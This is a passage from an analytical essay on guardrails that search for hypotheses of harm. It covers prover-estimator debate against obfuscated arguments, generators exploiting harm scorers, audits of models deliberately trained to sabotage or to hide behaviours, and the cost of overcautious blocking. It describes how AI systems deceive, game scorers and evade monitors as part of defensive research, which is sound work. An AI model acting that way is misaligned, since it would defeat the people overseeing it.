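Sometimes a person could check any single step of an argument, but there are far too many steps to check them all. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) studies how a dishonest prover can exploit this. For example, a quick test shows that the product of two enormous primes isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors. A dishonest prover says the number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but neither side can tell which, so the dishonest prover wins if the opponent has to point to a false one.

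In this protocol, the opponent is an estimator that only has to give each claim a probability. The prover then picks one claim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. Suppose one claim in ten is false, nobody knows which, and the estimator gives each claim 90%. A prover that bets "too low" on a random claim gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing from the lie.

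Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about the full protocol:

- **Soundness:** for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep its average gain close to zero with only moderately more computation. (The cost grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, so that number has to stay small.)
- **Completeness:** an honest prover that knows the answer to every claim can secure a positive reward, as long as its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the claims barely change the conclusion.

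Only completeness needs stability, so they say that an unstable argument reduces usefulness but not safety. In a harm-seeking search, however, the prover raises the alarm, so soundness protects against false alarms and completeness lets true warnings through. An unstable argument can therefore reduce safety, because a true warning may not get through.

Many true warnings are unstable because they describe a chain of events in which every step is necessary, as in the Überlingen collision. Suppose a disaster needs eight steps, all of which will happen, and the estimator gives each one a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. These small errors lower the probability of the whole chain to 0.43. If the warning instead rests on five independent pieces of evidence, any three of which are enough, the same errors only lower its probability to 0.99. Beth Barnes, who first described this kind of dishonest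 argument, makes a similar point in the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). Barnes reads the stability condition as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, including every argument that needs all its steps to be right.

Independent evidence can make an argument stable, but the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. Besides stability, the guarantees require the person in the final round to judge correctly. Irving adds that the estimator must know what the prover knows, for instance because the two are copies of one model and the estimator can read the prover's context. A generator that had read the pump supplier's source code could win arguments against an estimator that hadn't.

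The soundness proof also constructs the estimator for one particular prover. If the generator keeps learning, the estimator has to keep training against it, and consequence invariance limits how far the generator may steer that training. Brown-Cohen and Irving say the biggest open practical question is how to set up training that works. Barnes admires the mathematics but doesn't think it should make people much less worried about obfuscated arguments.

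### Running the claim

The strongest check is to test the hypothesis directly. The town can install the update on a spare pump of the untested type. If the pump stalls, that supports the hypothesis regardless of how the generator worded it or how the scorer rates alarming vocabulary.

Software security has the most experience with checking claims of harm. A vulnerability report is a claim that certain code can cause harm, and the reader can often test it by running the code. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, offered a bounty for such reports until AI made them very easy to write. In *Death by a thousand slops*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), wrote that by July about 20% of the year's submissions were AI-written junk and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

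The curl project first tried to discourage the people sending these reports. According to LWN, it asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Anyone it banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough, and curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

Then the reports got better. In March the project returned to HackerOne, its earlier reporting platform. A month later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the project was getting about twice as many reports as in 2025, that almost all of them were written with AI, and that 15–16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities. In etn.se's *New problem*, he credits the improvement mainly to better tools, since HackerOne had changed almost nothing.

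In November 2026 curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic runs for open-source projects. They came with reproducers, small demonstrations that trigger the problem. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

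Of the 45 findings, 41 described real faults, but only five of those were security problems. The one finding that was completely wrong had the issue backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A reproducer shows that the code misbehaves under certain conditions, but not that anyone will ever meet those conditions or that anyone would be hurt. Stenberg complains about reports that depend on combinations of options nobody would use, or on failures so regular that any developer would notice them at once. These reports are the software version of contrived hypotheses, and they can pass a test that runs the code.

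The reproducers don't fully explain the low number of invented problems. The models had improved a great deal since 2025, as had curl's other reports. The maintainers had also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which moved some findings into the "ordinary bug" row.

Other AI-assisted searches of curl also confirmed few vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Mythos model analysed 178,000 lines of the code (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*) and found one low-severity vulnerability (SecurityWeek, *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*). An outside engineer's week-long audit, probably with OpenAI's models, listed 22 issues. The project had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, wrote about the audit. But a search that finds few vulnerabilities can still be worth running. An Anthropic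 researcher using OSS Scanner had earlier found one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time.

A demonstration also shifts work from the reader to whoever makes the claim. Stenberg says that producing a demonstration used to be complicated and now takes a prompt or two. A guardrail could require the generator to submit a test with each hypothesis wherever a test is possible. Something outside the generator's control should run the test and decide whether harm occurred, because a generator that sets its own criteria will soon learn to make them easy to meet.

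### Predictions about unseen records

When nobody can run the claim, the hypothesis may still predict something about records that the generator hasn't seen. Suppose other towns have already installed the update and the supplier keeps their maintenance logs. If the pump fault is real, there is an 80% chance that the logs mention a stall soon after installation. If it isn't, the chance is 2%. The fault's posterior starts at 0.06. Finding a stall raises it to

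0.06 × 0.8 / (0.06 × 0.8 + 0.94 × 0.02) ≈ 0.72

and finding none lowers it to about 0.013. One look at the logs therefore moves the probability much further than any rewording of the hypothesis should.

The generator has to commit to its prediction before anyone opens the logs, or it can fit its story to whatever they contain. False hypotheses can also pass by chance. If the generator submits 100 of them and each has a 2% chance of a lucky prediction, about two will pass. The developer also can't reuse the same logs indefinitely, because each verdict reveals a little about their contents, and after enough verdicts the generator has in effect trained on them.

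The logs would look the same whether or not there was a secret sabotage plot, so they don't change the probability that there is one. This is the right result, because a test that has no bearing on a hypothesis shouldn't make it more or less credible.

It is also hard to separate causes from coincidences using records alone. If towns tend to install updates when their pumps are already failing, stalls will follow updates that didn't cause them. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum essay, raises this objection to the whole design, arguing that no amount of data can identify the correct causal model without either experiments or causal assumptions. One reply points out that some useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually precede effects. That is fair, but this assumption doesn't help here, because the stalls come after the updates whether or not the updates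 cause them. A trial on a spare pump does help, because the engineers choose when to install the update.

### A rival with a harmless explanation

A developer could also train a second generator, rewarded for the most probable *harmless* explanation of the same evidence. Suppose one of the older pumps lost pressure for a minute last week. The harm-seeking generator proposes a cracked valve (h), which the update will cause to jam. The rival proposes that the valve is sound and a crew was flushing the pipe (r). The estimator can compare them directly:

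P(h | D) / P(r | D) = P(h) / P(r) × P(D | h) / P(D | r)

The total over all possible hypotheses cancels out, so the estimator doesn't need to compute it. If both stories explain the pressure drop equally well, but the flushing has a prior of 0.2 and the cracked valve a prior of 0.01, the flushing is 20 times more probable. A good rival explanation also limits how probable the frightening story can be. The two can't both be true, so their posteriors add up to at most 1, and the cracked valve's is at most 1/21, or just under 5%.

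The rival hypothesis limits the probability of the harmful one only if the two can't both be true. "A crew was flushing the pipe" is compatible with a cracked valve, so on its own it sets no limit. Even a 5% chance may be far too high if the disaster is serious enough, so finding the rival more likely shouldn't automatically clear the action.

The method helps least with hazards that have no suspicious evidence, such as the untested pump fault. The natural alternative is that the pump "works as tested", which fits the past records exactly as well, so comparing the two hypotheses leaves their prior odds unchanged.

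A rival generator can exploit the estimator too. It is rewarded for reassuring stories, and in tests by Zhou and colleagues, reassuring sentences misled safety judges much more than alarming ones did. The ARBITER guardrail already pairs a harmless reading with a harmful one, but it learned to write both by imitation rather than from a reward.

### A scorer kept out of training

A generator can't have learned the particular mistakes of a second harm scorer that wasn't used in its training. The more mistakes the two scorers share, the less the second one helps. Suppose the training scorer gives top marks to 1,000 hypotheses, of which only 100 describe real harm. If the second scorer accepts 90 of those 100 and wrongly accepts 30% of the other 900, it passes 360 hypotheses. A quarter of these describe real harm, compared with a tenth before.

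Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, used different scoring methods for training and for the final test. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write prompts that make chatbots misbehave. During training, a language model judged success using rubrics that another model had written. For the final test, they gave the trained model new goals and measured success with detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool. Most of these detectors are fixed programs that look for particular patterns in the chatbot's answer.

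| Test | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Goals from training, judged with the rubrics | 33.9% | 85% |
| New goals, judged by the detectors | 20.9% | 29.4% |

The improvement is 51 percentage points on the first test and about 8 on the second. We can't attribute the whole difference to exploitation, because the goals changed along with the scoring, and Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant signs of exploitation in this model. They did find such signs in early experiments that used a detector directly as the reward. The attacks became simpler, and the model more often satisfied the detector without doing what it was meant to do. The detectors were therefore a useful check only while the model wasn't training on them.

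Choosing between finished models raises the same issue. The researchers picked the model in the table by its score on the training goals. Another version, trained against a different chatbot, scored higher on the new goals, at 37.8%. A developer who chose that version for its higher score would be using the detectors to select the model, so they would no longer be a fully independent test of it.

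Held-out scorers also have faults. A pattern-matching program can miss a success in an unexpected form, or count a refusal as a success. On some of the new goals, every model scored zero because the process that wrote the instructions had changed the goal so much that the detector no longer matched it.

Averaging a second scorer into the reward doesn't have the same effect as holding it back from training. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to elicit unsafe content, with half the reward coming from a moderation model and half from a judge with a rule for the specific goal. This helps because an attack that fools only one scorer earns at most half the reward, but training can still find attacks that fool both.

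A second harm scorer also does nothing about contrived hypotheses such as the sabotage plots, which even a perfect scorer would pass.

### What to ask people

Human review is the weakest check because people are slow and a well-written story can fool them too. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Charlie Steiner asks what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Irving answers that a systematic bias can undermine the method, though it may be possible to find protocols that withstand some kinds of bias. Irving is particularly worried about how much people like to believe that new safety schemes will work. In a harm-seeking search, reviewers who distrusted gloomy claims would throw out real hazards.

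The volume of reports makes the problem worse. By May 2026, curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026). Stenberg also says that AI-written reports are hundreds of lines long, often repetitive, and unreliable about how serious a problem is. Since late October, the project has asked people to file all but the most serious reports in public, partly so that outsiders can help assess them. A guardrail reviewing a company's private plans couldn't easily get that kind of outside help.

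Breaking a hypothesis into smaller questions can make it easier to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe two models arguing over a large change to a program. The dispute narrows to a single function, then to a library the function uses, and finally to which version of that library is installed. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program. Similarly, an engineer may well misjudge whether a three-page story about the water pumps is plausible, but can say within a minute whether anyone has run this controller on the older pumps.

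### Hazards nobody can try out

Some proposed actions could do harm on a scale that no trial can reproduce. Suppose an agent wants to release an engineered bacterium into a town's reservoir to clear algae. The generator proposes that the bacterium will spread downstream and make the region's water undrinkable within ten years.

| Check | What people can still do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Running the claim | Test the bacterium in a sealed tank | How it behaves over ten years in a river system |
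| Unseen records | Look at past releases of similar organisms | Whether this one will behave like them |
| Rival explanation | Compare it with "the bacterium dies out" | Existing evidence fits both, so the priors decide |
| Held-out scorer | Score the hypothesis again | Neither scorer has seen a disaster like this one |
| Human review | Ask biologists whether the mechanism is possible | How probable it is |

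The two strongest checks can test only small parts of the hypothesis or similar cases. The rest of the assessment depends on the estimator's prior and on expert judgement, and neither the estimator nor the experts have had feedback on a case like this. Debate doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to judge the final claim.

Curl's maintainers can reasonably give low priority to a flaw that nobody can demonstrate, but a guardrail that followed the same rule would approve the bacterium. Suppose the hypothesis that the bacterium is dangerous has a posterior of 0.05, and a tank test would reveal the danger only one time in ten if it were real. A clean result lowers the posterior only to about 0.045, so the guardrail should treat the bacterium as almost as risky as before.

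## What an alarm, or silence, tells the guardrail

The search raises an alarm if at least one credible hypothesis of serious harm survives the guardrail's checks. Otherwise, the result is silence. The search is useful only if it raises alarms more often for hazardous actions than for safe ones.

Recall, r, is the share of hazardous actions that set off an alarm. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe actions that do. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that an action is hazardous:

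- after an alarm: prior odds × r / f
- after silence: prior odds × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

Suppose 5% of an agent's proposed actions are hazardous (odds of 1 to 19), and the search flags 80% of the hazardous actions (its recall) and 10% of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate). Out of 1,000 actions, it raises 135 alarms, 40 of them real, and misses 10 hazards. An alarm multiplies the odds of a hazard by 8, which raises the probability from 5% to about 30%. Silence multiplies the odds by 0.22, which lowers the probability to about 1.2%.

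Now suppose the generator has learned to exploit the harm scorer and produces a frightening hypothesis for 30% of hazardous actions and 30% of harmless ones. The probability that an action is hazardous then stays at 5%, whether or not there is an alarm. The guardrail would do just as well if it blocked 30% of actions at random.

### Do false hypotheses only add caution?

In his February 2024 essay, Bengio considers false hypotheses less serious than missing ones, because a false hypothesis only makes the guardrail more cautious. He adds that they are easy to correct, because developers can sample them from the network, test them against the data and train the network to stop proposing them.

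To find missing hypotheses, Bengio would also draw from a more exploratory generator. He would have the network learn every theory people have proposed, so that it misses only theories no one has thought of.

His argument holds if the false finds are simply added to the real ones. Suppose the search with 80% recall also produces a false find for a random half of all actions. Its recall rises to 90% and its false-alarm rate to 55%. An alarm now raises the probability of a hazard only to 7.9%, but silence still lowers it to 1.2%. Silence is half as common as before, so the only downside is extra caution.

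But a search has a limited budget, and false finds can use it up. If the guardrail draws 20 hypotheses per action and each has a 10% chance of describing the real hazard, the search finds it 88% of the time. If false finds reduce that chance to 1%, the search finds it 18% of the time and would need about 210 draws to get back to 88%.

| What the search does | Recall | False-alarm rate | Probability of a hazard after an alarm | After silence |
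|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds most hazards, with few false finds | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Finds the same hazards, plus random false finds | 90% | 55% | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| Raises alarms regardless of the hazard | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Loses real hazards among false finds, which a perfect check then rejects | 18% | 0% | 100% | 4.1% |

The last row shows a limit of LawZero's argument that a bad hypothesis wastes only the computation needed to reject it. A perfect check makes every remaining alarm trustworthy, but it can't recover a hazard that the generator never proposed. Bengio wants a search so good that finding nothing "inspires confidence that none exist", but in this row finding nothing lowers the probability of a hazard by less than one percentage point.

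If 92 of every 100 alarms are false, operators will be tempted to override them. If they override half without looking, a search with 90% recall stops only 45% of hazardous actions, far fewer than the original search stopped.

A guardrail can cause harm by being too cautious, for example by blocking the emergency pumps during a flood. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) argue that blocking permitted outputs may withhold a warning or a remedy. They also prove that if a language model can produce any text, and no algorithm can decide which texts break a rule, then a guardrail that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

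This theorem doesn't establish how common such mistakes are, so a guardrail could still be right almost every time. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a policy specify an acceptable error rate for a particular pattern of use and a particular adversary. A search that is reliable on routine maintenance may be unreliable on proposals from an agent trying to get past it.

### The cost of caution in a simulated game

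The gambling game described earlier, which Bengio and colleagues simulated in 2024, shows the downside of caution even when no generator is exploiting anything. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a limit, which the researchers set at roughly the best lever's average payout in a typical game. The most profitable levers are therefore also the most dangerous.

Besides the guardrails based on the product, the credible set and the average risk, the researchers tested a fourth that was given the true pattern, which no real guardrail could have. It almost eliminated explosions at strict thresholds, but explosions were common at a threshold of 0.1. A player who pulls a lever 25 times, with a 10% risk each time, has a 93% chance of an explosion, so a threshold that seems cautious for one action can allow a high risk over a whole game. The guardrail based on average risk also prevented explosions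 at strict thresholds and allowed many at looser ones, and it generally yielded less reward than the guardrail given the true pattern.

With the credible-set guardrail, a higher α brought more risk, which increased the reward up to a point. But at a threshold of 0.1, the highest values of α began to reduce the reward because so many games ended early. With α near 0, the guardrail tended to overestimate the risk, so it was extremely cautious even at looser thresholds.

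The guarantee is available only at very cautious settings of α. Each of the 1,024 possible patterns has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. If α is above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing.

At high α, the guardrail tended to underestimate dangerous levers, and a good average hid this failure on the levers that mattered most. Measured recall can mislead in the same way if most of the test hazards are minor.

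Because the simulation had no learned generator or harm scorer, its results provide no evidence about exploitation.

### Measuring recall and false alarms

A developer can measure recall by planting hazards, for example by writing an update known to stall one type of pump and checking whether the search finds the problem. Only a hypothesis that describes the planted fault should count as a detection. Otherwise, a generator that raises alarms at random would get credit for some of the hazards.

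Measuring the false-alarm rate requires controls, which are actions known to be safe. The controls should resemble the hazardous actions as closely as possible. One example is the same update after an engineer has fixed it. Old logs are less reliable, because an action with no recorded harm may have done harm that nobody recorded. Bengio and colleagues point out that the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" make the same predictions while the recording works. If it fails, the data fit the second theory better. A search tested on such logs could be penalised for finding a real hazard.

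Anthropic has tried a similar test on its own audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and used two harmless models as controls. The automated auditor Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs had two hours to review the results. The researcher identified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each control.

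Petri's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but this evidence did not stand out among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A guardrail that averages its findings could miss a real hazard in the same way.

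The choice of controls also mattered. Both harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say that the scores alone would have exposed every saboteur if the controls had been as well behaved as the released models. A search can therefore look better than it is when the controls are easy to tell apart from the saboteurs.

Five models are also too few to measure either rate precisely. A search with a recall of 37% would find all three hazards about one time in 20. A search with a false-alarm rate of 78% would raise no alarm on either control about as often. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, a developer needs to test about 300 controls without a false alarm.

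Finally, people should review a random sample of the search's finds from real use, without knowing the scores or which finds come from planted hazards. The sample has to be random because the highest-scoring finds are the ones most likely to benefit from the scorer's mistakes. (Reading the top finds is still a good way to look for hazards, as it was in Anthropic's test.) The review shows what share of alarms are real, which makes it possible to estimate how common hazards are:

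share of actions that are hazardous = alarm rate × share of alarms that are real / recall

If the search raises an alarm for 13.5% of actions, reviewers confirm 30% of the alarms, and recall is 80%, then about 5% of actions are hazardous. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the reviewers' judgement and the measured recall.

### Hazards that nobody thought to plant

Developers can plant only the hazards they think of, and a generator trained on similar texts will probably produce the same ones. Its recall may be much lower on hazards that nobody foresaw than on planted ones.

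Audits of language models suggest that even the method of planting a behaviour matters a great deal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An auditing agent investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

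With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 58% of audits overall. For models trained on documents, it succeeded in 87% or 83% of audits, depending on how the models had learned not to confess. The four groups of models were the same size, so the average for models trained on conversations must have been about 31%. All four groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the difference comes from how the researchers planted them.

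Suppose a guardrail's recall varied as much, its false-alarm rate was 10%, and 5% of actions were hazardous. A developer who tested only the easier plants would conclude that silence lowers the probability of a hazard to 0.9%. If the real hazards were like the harder plants, the probability would be 3.9%.

More information did not always help the agent either. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it summaries of Petri's transcripts, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark measures recall but not false alarms.

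In a blind test reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), three of four teams of human auditors also discovered a hidden objective planted in a model. But they knew they were taking part in an auditing exercise, whereas a guardrail has no advance notice that the next action contains a problem.

Developers can reduce the problem by having people outside the project design the hazards and by using real accidents that happened after the generator's training data ends. They should also report recall separately for each kind of hazard. Even so, good results would not prove that the search finds unforeseen hazards. Bengio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar limit, that adversarial testing can refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare but can't establish it.

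Repeating the search may not help. If each run missed hazards independently, a second silent run would lower the probability from 1.2% to about 0.3%. But if the generator never proposes a certain kind of hazard, the second run misses it too, and the probability stays at 1.2%.

### Warning signs during training

Before the guardrail is in use, a developer can often detect exploitation of the harm scorer by comparing its scores with measurements that the generator isn't trained to improve. Here is an invented training log.

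| Training step | Average harm score | Average score from a held-out scorer | Median posterior | Distinct mechanisms per 1,000 hypotheses | Alarms on safe controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.010 | 140 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 150 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.0005 | 40 | 31% |

Up to step 5,000, the harm score and the held-out score both rise, which suggests that the generator is finding harm. By step 10,000, the harm score is still rising but the held-out score has fallen, which suggests that the generator is exploiting the scorer it trains against. The fall in the median posterior suggests contrived hypotheses, and the fall in the number of mechanisms suggests that the generator is repeating a few successful stories.

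Each of these signs can also appear when the generator is working properly. The held-out scorer may lack the engineering knowledge to recognise a real fault. The posterior can fall because the generator has moved from obvious hazards to rarer ones. Variety can fall because an action has only one serious hazard.

The rise in alarms on safe controls is harder to explain away, because the controls contain no real hazards. A fall in recall on planted hazards would be equally worrying. The controls and planted hazards are the most important checks, because exploitation that affects all the scorers and the estimator could still leave the other columns looking normal.

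The KL divergence is a poor warning sign. In the legal-reasoning model described earlier, accuracy fell by a third early in training while the divergence stayed below 0.01.

The developer should decide before training how large a change will stop the run. If the developer uses held-out results to choose a saved version, those results are no longer an independent test of it, so the chosen version needs to be tested on a new set of hazards and controls.

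### Does the harm bound assume what it should prove?

The theorems about harm probabilities could make silence stronger evidence of safety, because they show that the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true risk under certain conditions. One condition is that the true hypothesis is on the list and has a prior above zero. Critics object that this assumes much of what a safety guarantee should establish.

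*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post that the site automatically rejected under its rule against AI-assisted writing, makes this objection most directly. Confirming the condition would require checking that the system's possible models of the world include one that is right about everything relevant to harm, and anyone who could check that would have little need for the guarantee.

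In a forum post introducing the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, one co-author partly anticipated this. The co-author expected readers to object that the hard part is obtaining the "Bayesian oracle", the system that supplies the posteriors and harm probabilities, and agreed. The co-author described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs", which is less ambitious than a formal proof of safety.

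In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give the best reply to the charge of circularity. They allow any hypothesis that someone could express in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code of unlimited length. They argue that this includes every known scientific model, because a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation. The developer then has to assume only that some program describes the world correctly, and doesn't need to check that the hypotheses cover each possible hazard.

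This seems to answer the charge of circularity, but it makes the guardrail very cautious. If the prior halves with every extra bit of description, a true hypothesis that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior of about 10^−30. For a 95% guarantee, α would then have to be below about 4 × 10^−32. The credible set would include almost every short theory that predicts harm and that the evidence hasn't ruled out, so the guardrail would block nearly everything. Even in the gambling game, where the pattern took only ten bits to describe, the guarantee required a very cautious guardrail.

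The forum post's further claim, that the guarantee has no fallback if the true hypothesis is missing, is slightly too strong. The 2024 paper notes that, with independent data, the posterior in that case concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. But the hypothesis that best predicts ordinary observations can be badly wrong about disasters.

Suppose a pump stalls on one night in 10,000, and a harmless valve is open on half of all nights. One hypothesis has the correct stall rate but puts the valve's open rate at 53% of nights. Another has the correct valve rate but puts the stall rate at one night in a billion. The first diverges from the truth by about 0.0018 per night and the second by about 0.0011, so with enough data the guardrail would settle on the second, which treats stalls as nearly impossible.

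Even if the list includes the correct hypothesis, the guardrail may detect a danger too late. Suppose the correct hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe than the wrong one, which almost rules out stalls. Its prior is then about a million times lower, and each stall improves its relative odds by a factor of 100,000. After one stall, the wrong hypothesis would still be about ten times more probable, so the pump would have to stall a second time before the correct one became more probable.

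Bengio and colleagues do not claim to solve this problem in their 2026 paper. Their safety argument requires a guardrail using the exact posterior to keep the total added risk below a set limit, and they say developers must check or assume this for each deployment.
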